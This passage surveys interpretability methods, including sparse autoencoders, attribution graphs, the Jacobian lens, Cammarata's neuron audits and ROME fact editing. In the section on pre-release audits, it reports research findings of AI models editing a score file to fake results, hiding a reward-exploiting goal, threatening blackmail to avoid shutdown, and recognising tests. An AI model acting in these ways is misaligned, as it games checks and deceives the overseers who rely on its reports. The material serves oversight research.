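It is also doubtful that the features in a dictionary are the model's own units. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose reported in 2025 that dictionaries of 131,072 features, trained on the same layer of Llama 3 8B from different random starts, shared only about 30 per cent of their features. If a model had one true list of features and the method found it, the dictionaries should agree. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up the activations, but not a complete list of what the model uses.

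The sparsity penalty causes a related problem called absorption. An autoencoder might have one feature for "starts with S" and another for the word "short". The penalty is lower if the "short" feature also carries the information about the first letter, because only one feature is then active instead of two. The "starts with S" feature is therefore zero on "short", and anyone using it to find words beginning with S would miss this one for no visible reason.

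A feature can have a clear theme without reflecting anything the model learned. In 2025 Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights and on trained ones. Another language model described each feature, and the researchers scored how well the description predicted where the feature would be active. The scores were similar for both kinds of model. Text is full of sparse, recognisable patterns, such as individual words, and a random network preserves many of them. Saliency maps failed in a similar way when they outlined a dog in a photograph regardless of what the network had learned. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely comparing results with those from a random network and measuring how abstract the features are, since a feature for one word is much easier to get by accident than a feature for deception.

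The most damaging objection to sparse autoencoders came from researchers who had invested heavily in them. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results on using them to detect harmful intent in users' requests. An ordinary linear probe did almost perfectly, even on kinds of requests missing from its training examples. Classifiers built from a sparse autoencoder's features did clearly worse on those unfamiliar requests. The team gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority in its research.

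Defenders of sparse autoencoders reply that the method isn't suited to this task. A researcher who knows what to look for can label examples and train a probe, while a sparse autoencoder may reveal something nobody had thought of. In a 2025 experiment by Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, four teams tried to identify a hidden goal the company had trained into a model. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, and the one that could only chat with the model failed. Sparse autoencoders helped, but the successful teams could also search the training data, so the result doesn't show how much the autoencoders contributed.

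Because of such arguments, some researchers now judge tools by their usefulness. In late 2025, Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, and his colleagues proposed choosing a concrete task, comparing every method with the simplest alternative, and keeping whatever works best. This approach doesn't require knowing whether a dictionary contains the model's true features. But a tool that did well on past tasks may still give a false reading on the next one, so each important reading needs its own test.

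### From Dallas to Austin

A dictionary lists the features that are present but doesn't show how one leads to another. Attribution graphs trace these steps for a single prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) developed the method on a language model with 18 layers, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model.

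The researchers first train a more readable stand-in for the model's layers of neurons. Like a sparse autoencoder, it uses a large dictionary of features that are rarely active, 30 million in this case. But instead of rebuilding a layer's activations, it imitates what the neurons compute from their inputs. The imitation is imperfect, so for each prompt the researchers add "error nodes" that supply exactly the missing difference. They also copy the model's attention patterns, which govern how information moves between tokens, and hold them fixed. The effect of one feature on another is then a simple product:

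contribution = activation of the earlier feature × weight connecting it to the later one

The researchers draw these contributions as arrows, delete those that hardly affect the output, and group features with related meanings by hand.

Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate a group that makes the names of capitals more likely. Both groups of features lead to features that promote "Austin". The graph also contains a shortcut from Dallas to Austin, so both explanations are partly right.

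Because the graph describes the stand-in, Lindsey and colleagues treated it as a hypothesis and tested it on the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. The features for naming a capital hardly changed. They then replaced "Dallas" with "Oakland" in the prompt to identify the California features. When they returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". That answer could come from a separate step that looks up the capital of whatever state is represented, but not from a memorised link between Dallas and Austin.

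When Lindsey and colleagues test their predictions, they hold the activations before a chosen layer at their altered values, so some of the predicted effects on earlier features are bound to appear. They therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output, which this procedure can't guarantee.

The researchers estimate that the graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even in those cases the graphs cover only a small fraction of what the model does. In rhyming poems, for example, the researchers found features for the rhyme word before the model had begun the line in only about half of the poems. The model may not plan the other rhymes, or the stand-in model may lack features for those words. The method also takes the attention patterns as given, so it can't explain why information moved from one token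 to another.

### Words a model is disposed to say

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, July 2026) describes the Jacobian lens, a tool that takes less compute. The researchers used it mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and repeated the main results on other models, including Claude Opus 4.5. For each layer, the lens lists the words that the layer's activations make the model more likely to write, now or later.

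To build the lens, the researchers consider how a small change in a layer's activations h at one token would change the final layer's activations at that token and every later one. Back-propagation supplies the slopes. Averaging them over many positions in 1,000 texts gives one table of numbers, J, for each layer. To read an activation, they compute:

word scores = softmax(W · norm(Jh))

W contains the model's own output weights, and norm adjusts the overall size of the activations. An older method, the logit lens, leaves out J and applies the output weights directly. It works in the last layers but often gives nonsense in earlier ones, where the model represents the same words along different directions. Averaging the slopes across texts matters because a slope from a single text would mix up what an activation generally stands for with its use in that text.

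One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it showed up in the lens partway through the network. When the researchers swapped the strengths of the directions for "spider" and "ant" and left everything else in the activations unchanged, the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 two-step questions of this kind, the swap produced the intended answer in 70 per cent of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54 per cent on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

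Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the animal swap worked only because the direction for "spider" contains some of the direction for "8", in which case it would not be evidence of an intermediate step. They also swapped the answers directly. If the directions overlapped in this way, both swaps should take effect at the same depth, but the animal swap took effect about 17 per cent earlier. The lens readings for the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 also suggest intermediate steps. The number 21 reached the top of the list first, then 42, and finally 49.

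The researchers also used the lens to examine what probes detect. For 90 two-step questions, they derived a probe for the unspoken concept and split its direction into a part made up of lens directions, which accounted for roughly 10 to 15 per cent of the probe's variance, and a remainder. Swapping only the lens part redirected the answer in 61 per cent of trials. Swapping only the remainder did so in 28 per cent, and in only 6 per cent when the researchers stopped the concept from re-entering through the lens directions. Most of the probe's direction therefore had little influence on these answers.

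The same reading can matter for one task but not another. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and asked it to name the language, name a famous author in that language, or continue the passage. "Spanish" appeared in the lens in every case. When they swapped "Spanish" for "French" inside the model, it answered French for the language and Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez for the author, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

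The lens directions accounted for at most 10 per cent of the variation in a layer's activations. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that when the researchers removed the most active of them throughout the text, the model still wrote fluently and answered simple questions, but its performance on multi-step reasoning dropped to near zero. Gurnee and colleagues compare this small, widely used set of representations to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists think makes information available throughout the brain. They take no position on whether the model has experiences.

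### How far to trust the lens

Each lens direction belongs to a single token, so a concept that takes several tokens to express may appear only in pieces or not at all. "Prompt injection", a trick that hides instructions in text a model reads, appears as two separate words. The lens also shows that "spider" and "legs" are present without showing how the model relates them. Readings from roughly the first third of the network are mostly noise, and Gurnee and colleagues couldn't interpret some later ones.

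Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, offer a mathematical explanation for the noise. The lens replaces all the remaining layers with one linear step, but those layers bend and cut off signals. Even the best straight-line fit would miss this curvature, and the average slope the lens uses is not always the best fit. They prove that the average slope matches the slope of the best line when the activations follow a bell-shaped normal distribution. Suppose the rest of the network cubes a single activation. If the activation is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, both slopes are 3. But if it is always either −1 or 1, the average slope is still 3 and the best line's slope is 1. In the model Qwen3-8B, both kinds of error were larger in early layers, where more of the network still lies ahead.

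Yan and colleagues also found that a few pairs of positions dominate the average. Most of these pairs link a token to itself or its near neighbours, or involve one of a few positions with unusually wide influence. The lens therefore shows what the model will soon write, and some key concepts, better than it shows the full range of what the model might say later. A lens built from only the 10 to 20 per cent of positions with the strongest effects recovered intermediate concepts better than one built from all positions.

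Nanda tested the findings on a model from another company, Qwen 3.6 27B, and reported the results in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a set of reviews that Anthropic invited. He considers the core claims replicated, including the finding that a model can represent a concept in one language and answer in another. His experiments on poetry and arithmetic failed, possibly because of mistakes or because Qwen is a weaker model. On two-step questions, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept. He suspects that his questions were too easy and used pairs such as France and Paris, whose directions are closely related. The evidence for a separate intermediate step is therefore much stronger for Claude than for Qwen.

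### Reading models before release

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text is itself an output, and the computation behind the answer may be different. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 along two parallel routes, one for the approximate size of the sum and one for its last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of carrying the one. In another Anthropic study from 2025, researchers added hints to test questions. When a hint changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer, the model mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25 per cent of the time. Written reasoning is still useful evidence, because a model can carry out only a limited number of steps before each token and needs the text for longer calculations. Nanda expects this evidence to become less reliable as models carry out more steps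 without writing them down.

Developers have therefore begun to examine activations as well as text when they audit a model before release. Anthropic first included such tests in its published assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. In a later audit, of Claude Opus 4.6, the model was asked to improve a system's performance score but edited the score file instead. Anthropic reports that "manipulation" appeared in the lens as the model typed the false values. The misconduct was already visible in the file, so the reading helped to interpret it rather than discover it.

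Detecting what a model hides is harder. Anthropic tried it on the hidden-goal model that the four teams had investigated. Its training had led it to exploit supposed biases in the programs that score answers during training, and to conceal this. Gurnee and colleagues found "reward" and "bias" among the top 25 words in the lens even when the prompt was unrelated, such as a request to multiply 17 by 23. Neither word ever appeared in a comparable model without the hidden goal. Nanda was impressed, but warned that such narrow training can make a model represent its special subject all the time, while a model that acquired a goal in ordinary training might not.

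The lens may also show that a model behaves well only because it recognises a test. In one of Anthropic's scenarios, an email assistant learns that an executive plans to shut it down and that he is having an affair. Sonnet 4.5 never blackmailed him, but "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens as it read the emails. When the researchers suppressed these and related directions, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. This suggests that its good behaviour depended partly on recognising the test. Nanda points to a simpler explanation for at least part of the effect. Suppressing the direction for "fake" also makes the model less likely to write that word, and what it writes affects what it does next.

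He expects the lens to be good at suggesting explanations for odd behaviour, less good at confirming them, and prone to false alarms. Even a low rate of false alarms would be a serious problem in routine monitoring. If one answer in 1,000 is deceptive, a tool that flags 90 per cent of deceptive answers and 2 per cent of honest ones would flag 900 deceptive answers and 19,980 honest ones in every million. Only about 4 per cent of its warnings would be correct.

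*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports a stricter test. The researchers built a model that could recognise tests without mentioning them. Just before each reply, they used the lens to try to predict whether the model would produce a certain marker. They scored the predictions by the chance that a randomly chosen case with the marker would rank above one without it, so guessing scores 0.5. They compared the words Anthropic had used with a longer list of their own.

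| Prompts | Anthropic's readout | Longer word list |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 0.676 | 0.821 |
| BBH | 0.542 | 0.777 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.519 | 0.657 |
| Triggers | 0.446 | 0.516 |
| Median | 0.531 | 0.717 |

With Anthropic's readout, the lens did little better than guessing on three of the four sets of prompts. The longer word list improved the result considerably, but not enough to rely on it alone. These figures may not apply to commercial models, because a model built for an experiment may represent tests differently from one that learned to recognise them in ordinary training. But an auditor has to choose the words before knowing what the model represents, and here a poor choice would have made the model look unaware of the tests.

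## Are single neurons readable after all?

Researchers use probes, sparse autoencoders and the Jacobian lens to look for directions that can combine many neurons, because most had concluded that single neurons were too muddled to read. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who had helped establish that view, argued that it was largely mistaken.

### A neuron for cats and cars

The best-known polysemantic neuron is 4e:55, neuron 55 in layer 4e of the image classifier InceptionV1. Olah and colleagues described it in a 2020 article. It responded to "cat faces, fronts of cars, and cat legs", as quoted by Astral Codex Ten.

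The researchers considered and rejected the idea that these things might have something in common. When they adjusted the pixels of a picture to activate the neuron as strongly as possible, they got a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs or the shiny front of a car, not a shape that all three share.

*Zoom In* was generally optimistic that single neurons could be understood, including some that had at first seemed inscrutable. But it also described a neuron that detected cars and little else, whose signal was spread in the next layer over several neurons that mainly detected dogs. The network seemed to have replaced a clean car neuron with this mixture to save space, as the superposition hypothesis would predict.

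### GPT-4 explains GPT-2

In 2023 Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI tried to explain every neuron in GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019 with 307,200 neurons. They showed GPT-4 passages that strongly activated a neuron, along with the neuron's activation on each token, and asked it to describe briefly what the neuron responded to. They then gave GPT-4 only this description and some text, and asked it to guess the neuron's activation on each token.

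The score was the correlation between the guessed and the real activations. A perfect match scores 1, and guesses unrelated to the real values score about 0. Squaring the score gives roughly the share of the variation in the neuron's activation that the description accounts for, so a score of 0.7 corresponds to about half.

Only 5,203 neurons, or 1.7 per cent, reached that level. This count is generous because the test included passages chosen for making the neuron very active. On random passages alone, 732 neurons reached it.

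A low score doesn't show that a neuron has several meanings. The neuron may have one meaning that GPT-4 described badly, or GPT-4 may have guessed badly from a good description. Descriptions written by people OpenAI paid also scored low. The method did worse on larger models, which was discouraging for anyone who hoped to use it on the new models of the time.

### "Neural Networks Are Already Clean"

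Cammarata published his essay under this title on 15 October 2026. By then he worked at Goodfire, an American company that sells interpretability tools. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, he said he had studied InceptionV1 for thousands of hours before he saw, in about five seconds, that the pictures for 4e:55 share a V shape. A cat's face narrows towards the chin, and the front of a car seen at an angle comes to a point.

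The neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, while round shapes inhibit it. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* also lists V-shaped flames and fox faces. Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape is the feature they share.

Cammarata also reinterprets the dog neurons. In a passage that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes from the essay, he reports that more than a hundred neurons in InceptionV1 detect a pose, such as the direction an object faces, in cars, dogs and other things. If he is right, the network sent the car signal to the dog neurons because a car and a dog can face the same way, not to save space.

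Cammarata calls the general pattern "recursive generalization". A neuron starts by detecting one thing and comes to detect related things, each of which can lead to more. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Gradient descent could plausibly produce such a chain. Once the neuron responds to "diy", its outgoing weights make words such as "shelf" and "paint" more likely. Those words are also likely after "do it yourself", so increasing the neuron's incoming weights for that phrase lowers the loss.

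Under superposition, by contrast, two things share a neuron because they rarely occur together, not because they call for the same output. Later layers then have to use other neurons to tell them apart. So the two explanations lead to different predictions about the rest of the network, even when both fit the list of inputs that activate a neuron most strongly.

Some neurons that seemed to respond to unrelated inputs turned out to respond to a single pattern when Cammarata looked more carefully. One neuron responded mostly to "pr", but also to some Bengali text and to web addresses containing strings in Base64, a code that writes data as letters and digits. The strings encoded words with "pr" ("pro", for example, becomes "cHJv" in Base64). The Bengali text also fitted the pattern once it was translated.

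The essay's main figures come from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an Alibaba language model. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 per cent of "neuron poles" have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood.

A neuron pole is the positive or the negative end of a neuron's activity. GPT-2's neurons hardly ever go far below zero, so they have only one end worth describing. A neuron in Qwen3-32B multiplies two sums of its inputs:

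a = s(g·x) × (u·x)

Here x is the list of numbers the layer receives, g and u are two lists of weights, and s is a curve much like ReLU. The first factor mostly determines whether the neuron is active, and the second determines whether its activation is positive or negative. Positive and negative activations push the later layers in opposite directions, so it makes sense to describe them separately.

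Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis. The technical details are to appear in a companion paper, which IBTimes UK still described as forthcoming. Goodfire, which investors valued at $1.25 billion in February 2026, sells tools for reading networks, so it benefits if people believe that networks are readable. That is a reason to wait for the methods and for someone else to repeat the audit, though it doesn't make the findings wrong.

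### From 1.7 to 90 per cent

The 1.7 and 90 per cent figures measure different things, so the increase is not a reliable measure of progress. The older figure is the share of neurons for which GPT-4's description passed a numerical test of prediction. The newer one is the share of poles that appear to have one main job, in a different and much larger model.

Counting poles rather than whole neurons raises the figure in two ways. First, a neuron that responds to legal language at its positive end and recipes at its negative end has two clean poles, but their meanings are unrelated. Second, if each pole has a 90 per cent chance of being clean, independently of the other, both are clean in only 81 per cent of neurons.

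Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata went back to GPT-2 XL with modern AI tools and now thinks about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 neurons have just one main meaning. Sampling error would shift that figure by only about four percentage points either way. About eight of the 500 would have passed the 2023 test. The model is the same, so the increase must come from better descriptions, an easier standard, or both.

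An invented example shows how much the standard matters. Suppose a neuron has a single theme, and its activation is 4 on the 1 per cent of tokens that fit the theme and 0 on all others, plus random variation everywhere with a standard deviation of 0.5. Even a perfect description, which identifies exactly the tokens that fit, would account for only 39 per cent of the variation in activation. That gives a score of 0.62, so the neuron would fail the 2023 test. On passages chosen so that 5 per cent of tokens fit, the same description would account for 75 per cent and the neuron would pass.

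An auditor who looked only at activations above 2 would find that 99.7 per cent fit the theme, and would conclude that the neuron has one main function. With the threshold at 1, only 31 per cent would fit. Neither result is simply wrong, because the neuron mostly responds to the theme when it is strongly active, but weak activations also pass through its outgoing weights and affect the output. Head Topics notes that the figures for Qwen3-32B also depend on thresholds.

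Mowshowitz thinks the work is important but also warns against comparing 1.7 and 90 per cent directly. The missing comparison would use a language model to guess activations on random text from the new descriptions, and would report the same correlation measure as in 2023.

Model size may account for part of the difference. Cammarata argues that larger models learn neurons that respond to a narrower range of inputs, which makes them easier to recognise. But the superposition hypothesis can also explain this, because fewer features have to share neurons when a layer has more of them. Clearer neurons in large models would therefore be encouraging, but they wouldn't establish why neurons in small models are hard to interpret.

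### What counts as one meaning?

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK. He thinks Cammarata's definition of a neuron with one meaning is too loose, and several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him.

The definition is broad. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Cammarata proposes counting a neuron with two or three meanings as a single unit whose meanings belong together. On a strict count, his neuron for "iy", "diy" and "do it yourself" has three meanings: a pair of letters, an abbreviation and a phrase. Another of his neurons responds to the righteous feeling of having bought something cheap that works better than the expensive version. That description may be accurate, but an auditor who may use more elaborate descriptions can more easily find one that fits.

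Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, a sympathetic essay by Dean Ball, unintentionally shows the danger of misreading a neuron. He imagines one that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles, warships and insulin, among other things. The list seems random until someone notices that everything on it comes from Italy. People are very good at finding such links, even when they have nothing to do with the neuron.

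Suppose each description fits a random picture one time in ten. It will fit three unrelated pictures one time in 1,000, so someone who considers 5,000 descriptions should find about five that fit all three by chance. Finding a property shared by cat faces, car fronts and cat legs is therefore weak evidence by itself.

The flames, the pool table and the bullet train are better evidence, because a description based on cats and cars would not have predicted them. They would be better still if Cammarata had written down his prediction before seeing how the neuron responded. What counts as "pointed" is also a matter of judgement. According to Hindustan Times, the neuron doesn't respond to a dobermann's face, although breeders describe the dobermann's head as a wedge.

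Cammarata responds to the charge of looseness by arguing that grouping several meanings in one neuron probably isn't a problem for the network. In his view, the network groups them because it can treat them as similar, and people find the grouping odd because they sort the world by nouns. He now thinks of neurons less as detectors than as "control flow", the part of a program that determines what runs next. On this view, what a neuron lets through to the rest of the network matters more than how many nouns are needed to describe it.

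This answer works well for "diy" and "do it yourself", which should be continued in much the same way. It works less well for cats and cars, because InceptionV1 has to give them different labels, so other neurons must still distinguish them. But a neuron for fur would also respond to both cats and dogs, which need different labels too, and nobody calls such a neuron polysemantic. The cat-and-car neuron is like the fur neuron only if later layers use its output as a sign of a V shape. An experimenter could test this by changing a car's outline while leaving its other details alone, and checking whether the neuron's effect on later layers changes as the V-shape account predicts.

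### Combinations of neurons

Even a correct description of every neuron might leave a dangerous behaviour unexplained. Nanda gives a deliberately absurd example in Hindustan Times: when the neuron for pointed objects is active together with one for socks, it forms part of a plan to take over the world. Someone who read the descriptions of the two neurons would have no reason to suspect this.

Qwen3-32B's published dimensions imply about 1.6 million neurons, which can form about 1.3 trillion pairs. Nobody could inspect every pair, and a plan might involve many more than two neurons. The 2 to 4 per cent of poles that Cammarata has not yet explained would number between 65,000 and 130,000, enough to matter if some of them take part in the behaviour an auditor is looking for.

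The essay offers a partial reply. Cammarata compares a network to a crossword, in which each answer limits the answers that cross it. A later neuron might become active only when the "pointed" and "socks" neurons are both active. That neuron is also on the map, and an auditor who knew its inputs and effects might recognise the plan. What people call deception probably has many parts, so Cammarata thinks it may be easier to map the whole network first and then look for deception than to search for it directly.

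But a combination may not have its own neuron. Several neurons can each make a word slightly more likely, and the word appears only because their effects add up. The crossword comparison also assumes that mistakes show up as conflicts between neighbouring explanations. In ARC's network with 432 weights, small mistakes in describing single neurons added up instead. Head Topics reports a related objection, that understanding a model requires explaining how its neurons connect into circuits.

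An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" thought the essay might be remembered as a major moment in scientific history, while interpretability researchers, including Leo Gao, called it merely "fine", according to a post quoted by Mowshowitz. Cammarata himself considers it highly speculative that reading neurons might be most of what interpretability needs. Nanda's objections don't apply to his more modest claim that neurons belong in the toolkit.

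### Are neurons better than other directions?

If the axes of a layer had no special role, a random mixture of neurons would be as easy to explain as a single neuron. In its 2023 project, OpenAI tested this on one layer of GPT-2 Small. Random directions scored 0.061 on average, and single neurons scored 0.147. When the researchers repeatedly adjusted directions to make them easier to explain, the average rose to 0.718.

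Neurons were therefore somewhat more readable than random directions, as expected in a layer that applies a function to each neuron separately, but they were far from the most readable directions. The same control would be useful for Qwen3-32B. If auditors also found "one main job" for most random directions, the 90 per cent figure would reflect the auditors' judgement more than the neurons' readability.

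Studies of what neurons do together provide a different kind of support. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced circuits through the neurons of a Llama model without training a sparse autoencoder. The circuits were about as small as those built from an autoencoder's features. Roughly 100 neurons were enough to control whether a verb agreed with its subject. For questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", they found small sets of neurons for steps such as going from a city to its state, and changing those neurons changed the answer.

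This evidence is stronger than a list of descriptions because it comes from interventions, but it doesn't require each neuron to have exactly one meaning. A neuron with three unrelated meanings could still be a reliable part of a circuit on prompts where only one of them occurs.

Arora and colleagues chose their tasks in advance. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) gives a better idea of how common small circuits are, because its method searches for groups of neurons without specifying any behaviour. In Llama-3.1-8B, it found thousands of groups whose neurons support a common computation, such as one involved in grammatical agreement, fixed phrases, copying or arithmetic.

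The researchers tested whether groups of neurons were both necessary and sufficient for the model's behaviour, on prompts not used in the search. Groups of at most 128 neurons, less than 1 per cent of the 14,336 in each layer, passed both tests within at least one layer on only 10.3 per cent of these prompts.

The remaining prompts may depend on larger groups of neurons or on attention. Some may fail the necessity test only because other neurons take over when a group is removed, as later layers do in the hydra effect. This study counts the prompts that a small group can account for, while the audit of Qwen3-32B counts the poles that have a recognisable job. Neither measures how much of a model's behaviour is readable, so the results don't show that 90 per cent is unreadable in the first case or readable in the second.

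Researchers can also check a neuron's description against its weights. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) presents a language model built as a controlled testbed for interpretability and traces how the model completes "He stacked the blocks until the tower was very" with "tall". One neuron in the published circuit is active on only 0.12 per cent of tokens and responds most strongly to the word "good" in children's stories.

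The neuron's incoming weights are broadly consistent with this. They align most closely with the directions for "Good", "good", "exceptionally" and "Excellent", though "76" and "plasma" also rank high. Children's stories rarely mention plasma, so training may have done little to remove that match. Someone who read only the weights might still think the neuron had a second meaning.

### Readable neurons may not be the important ones

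A neuron can be easy to describe but contribute little to the network's performance. Google DeepMind (2018) tested this in image classifiers by deleting neurons and measuring how much performance dropped. Neurons with an obvious theme, such as cats, were no more important than neurons without one. Networks that did well on new images also withstood deletions better than networks that could classify only the images they had seen.

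In 2020, Matthew Leavitt and Ari Morcos went further by adding a term to the training loss that discouraged neurons from responding to only one category of image. In one network they reduced this selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without lowering accuracy, and in another, reducing it raised accuracy by more than two percentage points. Selective neurons may therefore be partly an unnecessary by-product of training.

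Neither result directly contradicts Cammarata. Leavitt and Morcos measured selectivity for categories such as "cat", so a neuron that detects V shapes would count as unselective. If most neurons in a large model have one function, the comparison between readable and confusing neurons also matters less, because there are few confusing ones. But the experiments show why an audit should weight neurons by their effect on the output. If the unexplained 2 to 4 per cent of poles accounted for a quarter of that effect, counting poles would not reveal it.

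### The parts of a model that are not neurons

About three quarters of Qwen3-32B's weights are in the layers that contain its neurons, and most of the rest are in attention. Neurons also pass information to each other through the residual stream, where superposition may remain even if every neuron is readable.

The residual stream of Qwen3-32B has 5,120 dimensions, but each layer has 25,600 neurons that write to it, each along its own direction. Because there are more neurons than dimensions, these directions must overlap. Some of the overlap may be useful, since neurons with related meanings should have related effects, and the rest is interference. Cammarata's evidence about what individual neurons respond to doesn't show how much of the overlap is interference.

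Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* argues that networks often don't represent the world as a set of straight directions. In one example, a model represents the position of a car in a simple simulated task. When the researchers moved the activations in a straight line from one position to another, the model's output became garbled on the way, and on some paths the car jumped to a different place. The positions seem to lie along a curve. Several neurons could each cover part of such a curve and have a clear meaning, but the position itself could be read only from all of them together.

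In Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, describes the layers of neurons as already fairly sparse and tractable. But he expects researchers to need different kinds of tools for the residual stream and attention.

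## Can knowledge of the inside improve a network without more data?

An engineer can change a language model by writing a better prompt or fine-tuning it on examples of the behaviour she wants. Knowledge of the model's inside is useful to her only if it lets her get better results than these methods do. Zeiler and Fergus met a similar standard in 2013, when they redesigned AlexNet after looking at its filters and lowered its error on the same photographs. Researchers have since tried changing language models' weights, their activations, the choice of training examples, and what the models learn from those examples.

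### Editing a single fact

GPT-2 XL completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) tried to change such answers by altering one matrix of weights. To find where the model recalls a fact, they first recorded all its activations in a normal run. In a second run, they added random noise to the numbers that represent "Space Needle", which usually made the model lose the answer. In a third, they kept the noise but restored the original activations of one layer at one token. If "Seattle" became likely again, those activations carried the information.

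Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring layer 15 at the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 of those points. Neurons contributed much more to this recovery than attention did, so Meng and colleagues concluded that neurons in the middle layers look up facts as the model reads the end of a name.

Their editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), treats the outgoing weights W of one such layer as a lookup table. The neurons' activations at the end of "Space Needle" are the key, k, and Wk is the value that the layer adds to the residual stream. Gradient descent finds a new value, v, that makes "Paris" likely without changing much else about the Space Needle. One formula then makes the key return the new value:

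new W = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

C measures how heavily ordinary text uses each direction among the keys, based on a sample of Wikipedia. Suppose the layer has two neurons, the Space Needle's key is (0.8, 0.6), and another building's key is (1, 0). The layer's output for "Paris" should rise from 0 to 1 for the Space Needle only. Without C, the formula adds (0.8, 0.6) to the weights, which also gives the other building an output of 0.8. If C is 9 for the first direction and 1 for the second, the formula adds about (0.21, 1.39) instead. The Space Needle's output is still 1, but the other building's is only about 0.21.

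Meng and colleagues used 7,500 invented facts to compare ROME with fine-tuning, making one edit at a time. The table shows how often GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one for the edited statement and its paraphrases, and how often it still gave the old answer a higher probability for similar subjects, whose answers should not have changed.

| Method | Edited statement | Paraphrases | Similar subjects |
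|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

The unedited model scored 78.1 per cent on the similar subjects, so ROME did little damage to them. An edit works in only one direction. After an edit changes how the model completes "The Space Needle is in", the model may still name the Space Needle when asked for a landmark in Seattle.

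### Finding a fact does not show where to edit it

ROME's success seemed to confirm that engineers can work out where to change a fact by finding where the network stores it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. If this were right, editing a fact should work best at the layers where tracing finds it.

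The tracing results had almost no relation to the success of the edits. At layer 6, which ROME edits by default in this model, the correlation was slightly negative, at −0.13. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 per cent. An engineer would therefore do just as well by ignoring the tracing results and always editing the same layer.

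Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact and that only some happen to do so. Each layer adds its result to a running total, so a strong enough change at one layer can override what the others contribute. Tracing may still correctly show where the information is, even if it doesn't show where to intervene. The experiments covered only short factual statements and fairly small models, but within those limits they remove much of the support that ROME had seemed to give to repairing a network by finding the faulty part.

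### Realistic tests and side effects

Most tests of editing had also been too easy. They gave the model the correct beginning of the answer before asking for each next token, and did not score anything it wrote beyond the expected length. A model that gets 80 per cent of tokens right on such a test would write only 41 per cent of four-token answers correctly, because all four tokens must be right.

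Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, let edited models answer real questions freely. Six methods had an average success rate of 38.5 per cent on Llama 2 7B, compared with about 96 per cent in earlier reports. Fine-tuning reached 61.1 per cent and ROME 58.5 per cent on that model, but on Llama 3 8B fine-tuning reached 56.0 per cent and ROME 69.1 per cent, so neither of the two was clearly better for single edits. After 1,000 successive edits, the methods' average success rate fell to about 10 per cent.

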